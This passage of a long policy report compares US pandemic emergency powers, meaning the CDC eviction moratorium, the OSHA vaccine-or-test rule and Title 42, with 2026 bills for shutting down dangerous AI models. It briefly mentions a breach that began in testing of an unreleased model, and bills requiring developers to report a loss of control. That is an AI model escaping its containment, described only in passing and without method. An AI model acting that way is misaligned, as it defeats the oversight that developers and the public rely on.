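| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

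Either bill would provide the explicit authorization that Roberts could not find in the HEROES Act. The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent officials from improvising with older laws. This would protect developers, but it could leave officials with no legal way to impose such a restriction if the new procedure failed.

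The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would require developers to report a loss of control, but it would allow an emergency order only when there is a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

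Neither bill has advanced far. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. As of September, the bill's history on LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), showed only its referral to committees. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills not passed by then will have to start again.

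The November elections gave Democrats incoming majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Members have also offered competing proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory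 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

### How 2026 compares with March 2020

Voters are worried about AI. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and in a September poll that AP reports, 64 percent thought AI had developed too fast. But the harm from AI, including the Hugging Face breach, is much less widespread than the harm in March 2020, when schools closed and millions of people lost their jobs in a week.

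The leading bills mostly impose duties instead of spending money, so they have identifiable losers. Developers would face audits and fines, and under the original FRONTIER Act states would lose the right to impose new safety obligations of the same kind. Spending provisions would be easier to pass. The June draft included one, $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models under voluntary agreements.

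The government could build on that office, but the FRONTIER Act would require much more. It would create a licensing system for private auditors and a new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. The Kill Switch Act would rely on the existing cybersecurity agency, which would have 90 days to write its first rules. By contrast, banks were taking loan applications a week after the president signed the CARES Act in March 2020.

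Congressional leaders have barely begun bargaining over a single AI bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders oppose it to protect their own authority. The largest difference from 2020 is that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override.

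Congress could still pass an AI provision quickly by attaching it to a must-pass bill. It has enacted a defense authorization act for 65 consecutive years, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on AI chip exports to this year's act. An agency already exists to enforce such limits, and they have bipartisan support after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. A power to shut down American models has less bipartisan support and no agency as ready to enforce it.

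### Waiting for visible harm

One could reply that Congress may act only after a disaster, so its record before one is weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. The history in this report partly supports that view. Congress protected swine flu vaccine makers in 1976 only after insurers' refusal to cover them had stalled the campaign, and it passed the PREP Act after the anthrax letters. In February 2020, almost nobody would have predicted the Senate's 96–0 vote for the $2.2 trillion CARES Act.

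The same history suggests that after a serious AI incident, Congress could probably approve money for repairs and compensation within weeks. Rules for developers would be much harder to pass, because the companies and states that object to them now would still object. Congress might also write those rules badly. Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." A mistake in a shutdown order, for example, could disable software that hospitals depend on.

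Passing a law early also carries risk. Lieu's bill, for example, might have missed the incident that drew attention to it because of its testing exclusion. A reasonable compromise would be to pass a narrow emergency power now, with a short expiry like the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, and leave the broader rules for longer debate. If Congress won't do that before a disaster, finished bill text and trained staff at the agency responsible for carrying it out would still help. The Senate went from McConnell's first draft to a final vote in six days, but the agencies that sent out the money had existed for decades.

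## The CDC eviction moratorium

The CARES Act's 120-day eviction ban covered only homes in federal housing programs or with federally backed mortgages. It expired in July 2020, and Congress did not renew it. On September 4 the CDC imposed its own ban on evictions for unpaid rent, which covered rental homes nationwide and carried criminal penalties. The CDC relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which nobody had used to stop evictions before.

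CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) protected tenants only if they gave their landlord a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. They had to state that they expected to earn no more than $99,000 that year (or met one of two other income tests) and could not pay the full rent because of lost income or extraordinary medical bills. They also had to state that they had sought government aid, were paying as much as they could, and would probably become homeless or have to move into crowded housing if evicted.

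Tenants covered by the CDC's order still owed all their rent, and landlords could add late fees and interest. Landlords could also evict them for reasons other than unpaid rent, such as damaging the apartment. The order did not apply in places whose own eviction bans were at least as protective.

The CDC reasoned that evicted people would carry the virus into relatives' homes and shelters. It cited a Census Bureau survey in which 32 percent of renters said they would move in with family or friends if evicted. It also cited a study from Shenzhen, China, which found that people living with an infected person were about six times as likely to catch the virus as other close contacts.

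### Twice to the Supreme Court

The order was due to expire at the end of 2020. Congress extended it by one month in the relief law it passed that December. The CDC then extended it three times on its own authority, finally to July 31, 2021.

Realtor associations and property managers from Alabama and Georgia sued. On May 5, 2021, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that section 361 did not authorize the ban and vacated it. Nine days later the court stayed its judgment while the government appealed, so landlords still could not evict. The court of appeals left the stay in place, and the realtors asked the Supreme Court to lift it.

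On June 29 the Court refused to lift the stay, evidently by a 5–4 vote. The justices do not always disclose their votes on the emergency docket, which handles urgent applications, usually with short briefing and no oral argument. But four justices said they would have lifted the stay, and *Divided court leaves eviction ban in place* (Howe, 2021) explains that a fifth vote would have been enough, so the other five must have voted against lifting it.

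One of those five, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the ban was illegal. In a one-paragraph concurrence in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, Kavanaugh (2021) said he would leave the ban in place because it would expire in a few weeks and the time would help officials distribute rental aid. But he warned that the CDC would need "clear and specific congressional authorization" to extend it past July 31.

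Congress did not authorize an extension, and the ban expired. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, put the number of renter households behind on rent at 6.5 million in *CDC Announces Targeted Eviction Moratorium Through October 3* (2021). On August 2 the White House said the CDC had been unable to find legal authority for a new ban. The next day, under heavy pressure from progressive Democrats, the CDC issued one anyway. The new order, *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021), applied only in counties where the virus was spreading quickly, but those counties held about 90 percent of the population, according to a news report in Western Today. President Biden acknowledged that most of the scholars his administration had consulted expected the order to fail in court, but he said the litigation would at least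 give states more time to pay out rental aid.

The realtors went back to court within a day. The district judge now thought the stay was unjustified but considered herself bound by the appeals court's earlier decision to keep it. On August 20 the D.C. Circuit again declined to lift the stay (*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2021). Six days later the Supreme Court lifted it by a vote of 6–3, without oral argument (SCOTUSblog, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2021). The first ban had lasted almost eleven months and the second 23 days.

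In June the Court had issued only an order and one justice's explanation, with no majority opinion, so it is not quite accurate to say that Biden ignored a ruling. The Delta variant had also changed conditions. Fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the new order's criteria in June, but more than 90 percent did by late August. Even so, the administration had good reason to expect to lose, since five justices had now signaled that they opposed the ban. The new order gave tenants about three more weeks of protection.

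### Two sentences of a 1944 law

The first sentence of section 361(a) authorizes regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states. The second allows officials, for "purposes of carrying out and enforcing such regulations," to provide for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures."

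The government argued that the first sentence authorized an eviction ban if the CDC reasonably judged one necessary to slow the virus. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), an unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court answered that the second sentence shows what kind of measure the first one means. Everything on the list acts on the disease itself, by finding, isolating or destroying it. An eviction ban affects the interstate spread of disease less directly, because only some evicted tenants move to another state, and only some of those are infected.

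The majority also worried that the government's reading put no limit on the CDC's power. The CDC could then presumably order free grocery delivery to sick people, or make manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home. Officials had mostly used section 361 to quarantine infected people and to ban sales of animals that carry disease. A 1975 rule, for example, banned the sale of small turtles because they spread salmonella.

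The majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the Court expects Congress to clearly authorize a power this large. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the majority treated as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. The ban also reached into landlord-tenant law, which traditionally belongs to the states. The Court called section 361 "a wafer-thin reed" for such a power. It cited the 1952 steel seizure case to show that even a belief that a measure will avert a catastrophe cannot replace authorization from Congress.

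Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He thought the first sentence plainly covered an eviction ban that was needed to contain an epidemic. He read the second sentence as adding a power to act on private property, such as infected goods, or perhaps as just emphasizing some ways of enforcing the rules. He quoted one of the statute's main drafters, who had told Congress in 1944 that the second sentence was there to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantine. He also found a precedent for the eviction ban from January 1920, when, during an influenza outbreak, New York's health department forbade landlords to remove sick tenants without its permission.

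Breyer seems to have the better grammatical argument. The second sentence describes ways of "carrying out" regulations that officials have already made under the first, and a list of enforcement tools is an unlikely place to put a limit on which regulations they can make. The list also ends with "other measures," though the majority could reply that courts ordinarily read a general phrase at the end of a list of specific items as covering only more of the same kind.

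Breyer's other arguments are less convincing. He pointed out that the law allows quarantine, which restricts a person more than an eviction ban restricts a landlord. But Congress dealt with detention in separate subsections and attached conditions to it, which suggests that it spelled out the drastic powers it wanted to give. He also noted that in December 2020 Congress had extended an order "issued... under section 361" without objecting to the CDC's reading of the law. Congress might have agreed that the CDC had the power, but it might equally have used its own authority to extend the ban for only one month.

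The dissent's strongest argument may be procedural. Under the test Breyer cited, the Supreme Court should lift a lower court's stay only if that court had "demonstrably" erred. Judges had disagreed about section 361 (the Sixth Circuit, for instance, had ruled against the CDC in July), so the question was at least debatable. Breyer wanted full briefing and argument before the Court decided a question that would, he wrote, "impact the health of millions." The majority replied that the parties had thoroughly briefed the case twice. Full argument would have taken the case well past October 3, when the new ban was due to expire, so the government would have kept the ban in force for its full term before the Court decided the case.

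### Did the bans slow the virus?

In defending its August order, the CDC cited research that linked the end of state eviction bans to more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths. These figures match those in *Expiring Eviction Moratoriums and COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality* (Leifheit, Linton et al., 2021), which followed the 44 states that banned evictions at some point between March 13 and September 3, 2020. During that time, 27 of them lifted their bans and 17 did not (CalMatters, 2020). The researchers compared changes in cases and deaths between the two groups, adjusting for testing, stay-at-home orders, school closures and mask mandates.

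Leifheit and colleagues estimated that sixteen weeks after a state's eviction ban ended, the state had 2.1 times as many new cases as it would otherwise have had (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9) and 5.4 times as many deaths (3.1 to 9.3). They put the national total at 433,700 extra cases and 10,700 extra deaths.

The main difficulty is that states often lifted several restrictions at about the same time. One of the researchers acknowledged this in an interview with the Center for Public Integrity and said they had tried to account for it with a database of other policies. But no database records how many people went back to bars or stopped being careful. The effect on deaths is also hard to explain, since evictions would have to increase deaths fivefold within four months while cases only doubled. The researchers thought missed cases might be part of the reason.

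In *Eviction Moratoria Expiration and COVID-19 Infection Risk Across Strata of Health*, Sandoval-Olascoaga, Venkataramani and Arcaya (2021) used insurance records for 509,694 people, half of whom had been diagnosed with COVID-19. Twelve weeks or more after a state lifted its eviction ban, its residents' risk of a diagnosis was 1.83 times that of people in states that had kept theirs. For people with several existing illnesses, the ratio was 2.36. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the bans ended, which makes the comparison more credible.

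They also found that people in their data were no more likely to move to a new ZIP code after a ban ended. They concluded that most of the added risk came from infections spreading through the community after other people's evictions. That is possible, particularly since the data left out people on Medicaid and people without insurance, who are probably more likely to face eviction. But the result would look the same if evictions had little to do with the added risk and the states that lifted their bans had reopened faster. Risk also rose in areas with little poverty, where one would expect fewer evictions.

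The most skeptical study is a preprint by Hatamyar and Parmeter (2023), *Local Eviction Moratoria and the Spread of COVID-19*. They first repeated the state comparison with newer statistical methods for policies that end at different times in different places. Cases still rose after the bans ended, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. They then looked at 59 counties in 30 cities, because a city may keep its ban after the state ban ends. Austin, for example, kept its ban through 2020, although the Texas ban ended in May. They found no robust effect on cases or deaths at the local level either.

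Their study's confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial effect, so they have not shown that the bans did nothing. Some of their models also control for the number of eviction filings. If a ban slows the virus by preventing evictions, holding evictions constant removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. However, one of their methods showed no significant effect even without any controls. In a simulation, by contrast, Nande and colleagues (*The effect of eviction moratoria on the transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, 2021) found that evictions led to significantly more infections. The increase was especially large when the simulated city had more evictions and more contact between people in its poorer neighborhoods. But this result depends on assumptions about where evicted people go.

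The bans probably prevented some infections. The figure of 10,700 deaths looks too uncertain to rely on heavily, and it measures the effect of state bans that ended before the CDC's began.

### Filings, rent and a slow rescue

Evidence on the CDC's ban comes mostly from counts of eviction filings, the court papers a landlord submits to start a case. GAO reported in March 2021 that filings stayed below their 2019 level through the end of 2020 but rose gradually under the CDC's ban. They rose more in places without a state or local ban, which suggested that some tenants did not know how to use the federal one. Hatamyar and Parmeter saw no obvious change in filings in the 30 cities they studied when the federal ban took effect.

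Both findings probably understate the order's effect. The CDC let landlords file cases during the ban but not remove tenants, so a filing in October 2020 might not have led to an eviction until the following August, if at all. All 30 cities in Hatamyar and Parmeter's sample had also passed their own bans, some still in force.

Eviction Lab (2024), a research group at Princeton University, found that eviction filings during the pandemic were 44.7 percent below normal in the places it could study, which are home to about a tenth of the country's renter households. It estimated that more than 9,000 additional renters would have died there if filings had stayed at their usual level. The estimate covers deaths from any cause, because the death records do not give causes. It also does not isolate the CDC's share of the effect, since local bans, closed courts and relief payments all helped keep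 filings down.

Landlords bore much of the moratorium's cost while it was in force. The realtors who challenged it told the Supreme Court that they had lost thousands of dollars in rent, and the majority noted that many landlords have modest means. A landlord with two apartments might have a mortgage payment due every month and a tenant who had not paid rent for a year and, with no savings, was unlikely to repay it. The National Apartment Association, a landlords' group with an obvious interest in a high figure, claimed in a July 2021 lawsuit that federal aid would leave more than $26 billion of rental debt uncovered.

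Congress meant to solve this with rental aid, appropriating $25 billion in December 2020 and about $21.5 billion more in March 2021. But states and cities had to set up hundreds of new programs to distribute it, many of which asked tenants and landlords for extensive paperwork. According to Treasury Department figures, they had paid out only about $5.1 billion, or 11 percent of the total, by the end of July 2021. If the money had arrived by spring, the government would have had much less need for the August order, and landlords would have had less reason to fight it.

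The government may still have to pay some landlords directly. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit allowed a group of them to seek compensation for their claim that the CDC had taken their property by forcing them to house tenants who were not paying rent. The government argued that an illegal order cannot count as a taking by the United States, but the court rejected this because the CDC had acted in good faith within its ordinary duties. An AI developer that had to open its data center to outsiders under an emergency order might make a similar claim. The claim would be weaker if the order only required the developer to switch off a model, since nobody would be occupying its property.

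### Ships, masks and the border

The CDC used the Public Health Service Act for three other sweeping measures during the pandemic.

| Measure | Main provision | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction bans | Section 361 | September 2020 to July 2021, then August 3–26, 2021 | The first expired, and the Supreme Court ended the second |
| Cruise-ship orders | Section 361 | March 2020 to January 2022 | Expired, but had been unenforceable in Florida since July 2021 |
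| Transport mask rule | Section 361 | February 2021 to April 2022 | A district judge vacated it |
| Border expulsions ("Title 42") | Section 362 | March 2020 to May 2023 | Ended with the public health emergency |

The case for stopping cruise ships was easy to understand, since more than 700 of the 3,711 people aboard the Diamond Princess had caught the virus in February 2020. The cruise industry announced its own suspension the day before the CDC's first "no sail" order in March, so it had little reason to sue. The dispute began only when the companies wanted to sail again and the CDC required test voyages and other conditions first. Florida sued over the lost business, and in June 2021 Judge Steven Merryday held that the conditions probably exceeded section 361. He read the list in the section's second sentence as a limit on the CDC's power, two months before the Supreme Court did. An appeals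 court put his ruling on hold, then lifted the hold six days later.

The mask rule covered planes, trains, buses and stations. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, also in Florida, vacated it nationwide in April 2022. The closest word on the statute's list was "sanitation," which she read to cover measures that clean something, and she held that masks do not. She also faulted the CDC for skipping public comment and not explaining the rule adequately. Eleven days later Paul Byron, another judge in the same federal district, decided that the CDC did have the power. The government appealed Mizelle's ruling but did not ask for a stay, and the rule had been due to expire two weeks after her ruling anyway. In 2023 an appeals court vacated her judgment because the dispute was over, without settling whether the CDC can require masks on public transport.

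The government based the border expulsions on the next section of the act, Section 362, which lets it suspend "the introduction of persons" from a country if a disease there creates a serious danger. Officials used it to expel migrants about 2.8 million times, usually without letting them apply for asylum. In March 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that the government could probably expel families under this power, though not to places where they would face persecution or torture.

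By then the Biden administration wanted to end the expulsions, and it announced that they would stop in May 2022. A group of states sued to keep them, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the change because the CDC had not taken public comment first. That November a judge in Washington struck down the expulsion policy as arbitrary. The Supreme Court stayed his ruling 5–4, again at the request of states, and the policy continued until the public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023.

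The public health benefit of Title 42, the CDC policy used to expel migrants at the border, was doubtful. AP reported in October 2020 that the CDC's own experts had objected to the first order and that the White House had pushed it through. Expulsion carried no legal penalty, so many people tried to cross again. The share of people whom border agents caught more than once in a year rose from 7 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2021.

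The wording of the statute explains much of the difference. Section 362 is about keeping people out of the country, whereas section 361 does not mention rent. But wording does not explain all of it, because the CDC also lost the cases on masks and ship inspections in at least one court, even though both are much closer to disease control than evictions are. Who could sue also mattered. Landlords had trade associations and lawyers, and Florida had a tourism industry to protect, while migrants expelled within hours had little chance to reach a judge. Courts also tend to defer to the government at the border and to be suspicious when a federal agency takes over something the states normally regulate.

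Section 361 would be useless to an official facing an AI emergency unless the emergency involved a disease. The danger is in using some other old law the same way. For instance, a power to inspect or recall defective products might support an order to withdraw one dangerous model, but it would be a much weaker basis for stopping every developer in the country from training new ones, even if that seemed sensible at the time. A less obvious risk, seen in the border case, is that states or companies that depend on an emergency order may go to court to keep it after the agency that issued it wants to end it.

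## The OSHA vaccine-or-test rule

On September 9, 2021, two weeks after the Supreme Court ended the eviction ban, President Biden announced a plan to get more Americans vaccinated. The largest part was a rule for companies with at least 100 workers, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, would write. A 1970 law tells OSHA to issue an emergency temporary standard, a workplace rule that takes effect at once without prior public comment, when a new hazard puts employees in grave danger. That power fit the vaccine rule much more closely than the CDC's clause about fumigation and pest control fit the eviction ban, but the Supreme Court blocked the OSHA rule too.

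### A power with a poor record

OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and offer a public hearing before it issues an ordinary standard. It can issue an emergency standard without those steps only if it shows that employees face "grave danger" from a toxic or harmful substance or agent, or from a new hazard, and that the emergency standard is necessary to protect them.

Grave danger means more than the "significant risk" that justifies a permanent standard. In a 1974 pesticide case, the Fifth Circuit said it meant incurable, permanent or fatal harm, not temporary nausea or blurred vision. OSHA has also failed the necessity test. In 1984 the same court accepted that 80 deaths from asbestos over six months would be a grave danger, but it rejected the emergency standard because OSHA could have enforced its existing asbestos rules more strictly.

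An emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months. The agency can therefore act quickly by postponing the public debate.

Before the pandemic, OSHA had issued nine emergency temporary standards. Opponents challenged six of them, and courts upheld only one in full, according to the Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business et al. v. Department of Labor* (2022), the decision that blocked the vaccine rule. OSHA issued a tenth in June 2021 to protect health care workers from COVID-19. It withdrew nearly all of that standard in December, the Congressional Research Service (2022) reports. No court had yet decided what counts as a "new hazard."

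### What employers had to do

OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) came out on November 5 and covered about 84 million people, roughly two-thirds of private-sector workers. Employers could require vaccination or let each worker choose between vaccination and a weekly test with a mask at work. The deadline for vaccination or testing was January 4, 2022.

A supermarket cashier who did not want the vaccine could keep her job by testing every week if her employer allowed it, but OSHA did not make the employer pay for the tests or masks. The agency reasoned that employers should pay for vaccination, the better protection, and that workers who chose the weaker one could pay for it themselves. If she refused both vaccination and testing, the employer had to keep her out of the workplace. An employer that broke the rule faced a fine of up to $13,653 per violation,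 or up to $136,532 if it was willful.

The rule exempted people who worked alone, entirely from home or entirely outdoors, and it allowed medical and religious exceptions. OSHA estimated that only 9 percent of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify for the outdoor exemption. The rule covered companies with at least 100 employees because OSHA was confident that they had the staff to comply quickly. That threshold made administrative sense but had little to do with who was most likely to catch the virus.

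### How OSHA counted the lives

OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. Baxter and Broughel (2023) reconstructed the calculation in *A Revised Economic Analysis for OSHA's COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing*.

OSHA started with 74.3 million covered workers outside health care, of whom 28.7 million were not fully vaccinated. It assumed that the share of employers with a strict vaccine mandate would rise from 25 to 60 percent. It also assumed that workers without an exemption at those companies would get vaccinated or work from home, and that nobody would quit. At the other companies, it assumed that everyone except the firmly reluctant would prefer a vaccine to weekly tests. On these assumptions, 20.8 million more people would get vaccinated. OSHA then applied the death rates of unvaccinated people, with some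 downward adjustments, and estimated that the rule would prevent 6,830 deaths among workers aged 18 to 64.

The hospital figure is much weaker. OSHA divided the 6,830 deaths by 2.4 percent, the share of hospitalized COVID-19 patients aged 18 to 49 who died. But many of the deaths it expected to prevent were among people over 50, who are more likely to die once hospitalized, so the method greatly overestimated hospital stays. It implied that a third of infected unvaccinated workers would be hospitalized, whereas data from Washington State suggested about 5 percent.

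With corrected inputs, Baxter and Broughel estimated that the rule would have prevented 36,674 hospitalizations and 6,003 deaths. Their paper comes from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, and they conclude that the rule's costs would have exceeded its benefits. But that conclusion depends on valuing each life at about $841,000, the person's expected future output. They acknowledge that the rule passes a cost-benefit test at $10 million per life, which is closer to what federal agencies normally use.

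The estimate of lives saved therefore holds up fairly well under hostile review, with one large reservation. Both calculations attribute every vaccination during the six months to the rule, although some people would have gotten vaccinated anyway. But neither counts the family members and customers whom vaccinated workers might have avoided infecting. The benefits also depended on the course of the pandemic. A benefit-cost study of the vaccination mandates (corresponding author Lisa Robinson of Harvard) found that the mandates might prevent about 20,000 deaths in a bad scenario but would probably not be worth their cost if the pandemic was fading.

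### Ten weeks in court

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2021 | OSHA publishes the rule, which takes effect immediately |
| November 6 | The Fifth Circuit stays it |
| November 12 | The Fifth Circuit extends the stay |
| November 16 | A lottery sends all the cases to the Sixth Circuit |
| December 15 | The Sixth Circuit splits 8–8 on whether all its judges should hear the case first |
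| December 17 | A three-judge panel lifts the stay, 2–1 |
| January 7, 2022 | The Supreme Court hears oral argument |
| January 13 | The Supreme Court stays the rule, 6–3 |
| January 26 | OSHA withdraws it |

The Fifth Circuit first blocked the rule in a brief order that cited "grave statutory and constitutional issues." Six days later, its full opinion held that the rule probably exceeded OSHA's authority and was badly tailored. The judges thought it was too broad, because it treated a security guard on a lonely night shift like a meatpacker in a cramped plant, and also too narrow, because it did nothing for someone with 98 coworkers.

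Opponents can challenge an OSHA standard in the appeals court for the region where they live or do business. If petitions reach several of these courts within ten days, a judicial panel draws one court at random to hear them all. Each court gets one entry no matter how many petitions it has received, so both sides have a reason to file in courts they expect to be friendly. By the time of the draw, all twelve regional courts had received petitions. Labor unions had filed in five of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth Circuit Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard*. Some unions wanted a stronger rule, but they may also have filed to improve the chances of drawing a friendly court.

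The draw did little to determine the outcome, because the Sixth Circuit's judges were evenly divided. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton and seven colleagues wanted the full court to take the case immediately, but they were one vote short. Sutton argued that such a broad power needed unmistakable support from Congress. The case stayed with a three-judge panel, two of whose members thought the rule was probably lawful.

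When the panel revived the rule, OSHA promised to issue no penalties before January 10, and none under the testing requirement before February 9. The rule was legally in force for about 28 days, in two stretches, but OSHA never enforced the rule's central requirement.

### A hazard at work or a hazard of life

In an unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court's majority accepted that OSHA may regulate dangers at work but held that COVID-19 is not an occupational hazard in most workplaces. The majority noted that people also catch it at home, at school and at sporting events, and compared the risk to those of crime and air pollution. It thought that if OSHA could regulate every danger people also face on the job, it could regulate almost anything.

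As in the eviction case, the majority applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorization from Congress. It also noted that OSHA had never issued a similar rule in its half century, and it quoted Sutton's point that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday." The majority declined to weigh the lives saved against the costs to employers, saying that elected officials should make that choice.

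Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, who had also dissented in the eviction case, wrote a joint dissent. They argued that a virus first identified in January 2020 is plainly a new hazard, and that the statute does not require a hazard to exist only at work. OSHA already regulates hazards that also exist outside work, including inadequate fire exits, faulty wiring, excessive noise and unsafe drinking water. They added that workers have less control over their exposure on the job, where they cannot easily avoid coworkers or customers. OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of workplace outbreaks, including in ordinary stores and offices. Congress had also given the agency $100 million in March 2021 to protect workers from COVID-19.

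The dissent has the better reading of the statute's text. The majority did not really dispute that the virus was new, harmful and dangerous to employees, and it expressly took no position on whether the rule otherwise met the tests for an emergency standard. The majority's line about vaccination is a little unfair, because the rule let employers offer masks and tests instead. However, the majority could fairly say that a workplace fire usually starts with something in the building, which the employer controls, while employees bring the virus in with them. A vaccine also protects people outside work, so a vaccine requirement looks more like public health policy than a rule about fire exits does.

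Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, went further in a concurrence. He wrote that the decision belonged to the states and Congress, and that if the 1970 law did give OSHA such wide discretion, it would probably be unconstitutional, because Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without real limits. Only these three justices signed the opinion, but it matters for anyone drafting an AI emergency law, because a very broad grant of power might satisfy the major questions doctrine and still lose their votes. Numerical triggers, like those in the two House bills on dangerous AI models, would help limit such a grant.

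### The rule OSHA could have written

The majority wrote that OSHA could issue narrower rules, such as ones protecting researchers who handle the virus or regulating "particularly crowded or cramped environments." A standard for meatpacking plants would probably have qualified.

A smaller rule would have protected fewer people. By OSHA's method, a rule covering a tenth of the 84 million workers would have saved about 650 lives if those workers faced only average risk, and probably more if they worked in crowded plants. If it had stayed in force for six months, it would very likely have done more good than a rule that OSHA never fully enforced. OSHA could also have issued several narrower standards and let opponents challenge them one by one. The rule it chose treated all industries alike, so the Court had no obvious part to leave in force when it blocked the rule.

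OSHA could also have emphasized masks, tests and better ventilation, which look more like ordinary workplace protections than vaccination does. It had a good medical reason to prefer vaccines, but that choice gave opponents their best argument.

The same distinction would limit OSHA in an AI emergency. The agency could plausibly issue an emergency standard for employees in a chemistry lab where an AI system runs the equipment, because the job creates the danger. It could do little about a model that helps strangers attack a power grid, because employees would face that danger only as everyone else does.

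### Nearly two years in

Timing also hurt the rule. When the Court ruled, the pandemic was about two years old and vaccines had been available to Americans for more than a year. Congress had passed several relief laws, none of which required vaccination, and in December 2021 the Senate had voted to disapprove the rule. OSHA took almost two months after Biden's announcement to write it. That was quick for a rule whose published text and supporting analysis ran to more than 150 pages, but it made skipping public comment on grounds of urgency harder to justify.

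OSHA's earlier position further weakened its case. In 2020, the AFL-CIO, a union federation, sued to force the agency to issue a COVID-19 emergency standard. The government told the court that the law did not authorize "sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace, and Gorsuch later quoted this against the agency.

OSHA reasonably answered that the Delta variant had made the virus much more contagious and that milder measures had failed. By the time of the ruling, the even more contagious Omicron variant was spreading. Average daily cases had risen from about 71,000 when OSHA issued the rule to about 751,000 on January 10. The danger was arguably as urgent as ever, but a court may find it hard to see an emergency as urgent once officials have spent many months handling it by other means.

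The way the White House talked about the rule also supported the majority's suspicion that the government had started with a public health goal and then looked for an agency to pursue it. On the day of Biden's speech, a television journalist wrote on Twitter that using OSHA was "the ultimate work-around" for a federal vaccine requirement, and Ron Klain, Biden's chief of staff, reposted it. The Fifth Circuit quoted the phrase, and Gorsuch picked it up. Biden himself had presented the rule as part of a plan to extend vaccine requirements to about 100 million Americans, and had said much less about dangers particular to work. These statements did not change what the statute allows, and the majority might have ruled the same way without them.

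### Employers who moved early

The announcement may have changed some behavior before the courts blocked the rule, but the evidence is thin. In a November 2021 survey cited by Baxter and Broughel, 32 percent of employers said they would require vaccination only if the rule took effect. That suggests the rule mattered to their plans and that many were waiting for the courts to decide.

Starbucks is a clearer example. Around New Year it told its U.S. employees to get vaccinated or test weekly by February 9, and it dropped the requirement within a week of the Supreme Court's ruling. Some workers may have already gotten vaccinated, which the ruling could not reverse.

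Nobody seems to have measured how many people across the country got vaccinated because of the OSHA rule. Its effect would be hard to isolate, because fear of the Delta variant was also leading people to get vaccinated that autumn, and some large employers, including Tyson Foods and United Airlines, had announced their own mandates in August, before Biden's speech. Health care providers and federal contractors faced separate federal requirements. The Supreme Court let the requirement for health workers take effect on the same day it blocked the OSHA rule.

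## Vaccine requirements attached to federal money, contracts and jobs

In January 2022, the Supreme Court allowed the vaccine requirement for health workers at hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. But lower courts blocked President Biden's requirements for other people the government pays. One court blocked the requirement he put into federal contracts, nationwide and before its deadline arrived. Another blocked his requirement for the government's own civilian employees.

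| Who had to be vaccinated | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of Medicare and Medicaid facilities | The health secretary's power to set health and safety conditions | The Supreme Court allowed it 5–4, and the government withdrew it in August 2023 |
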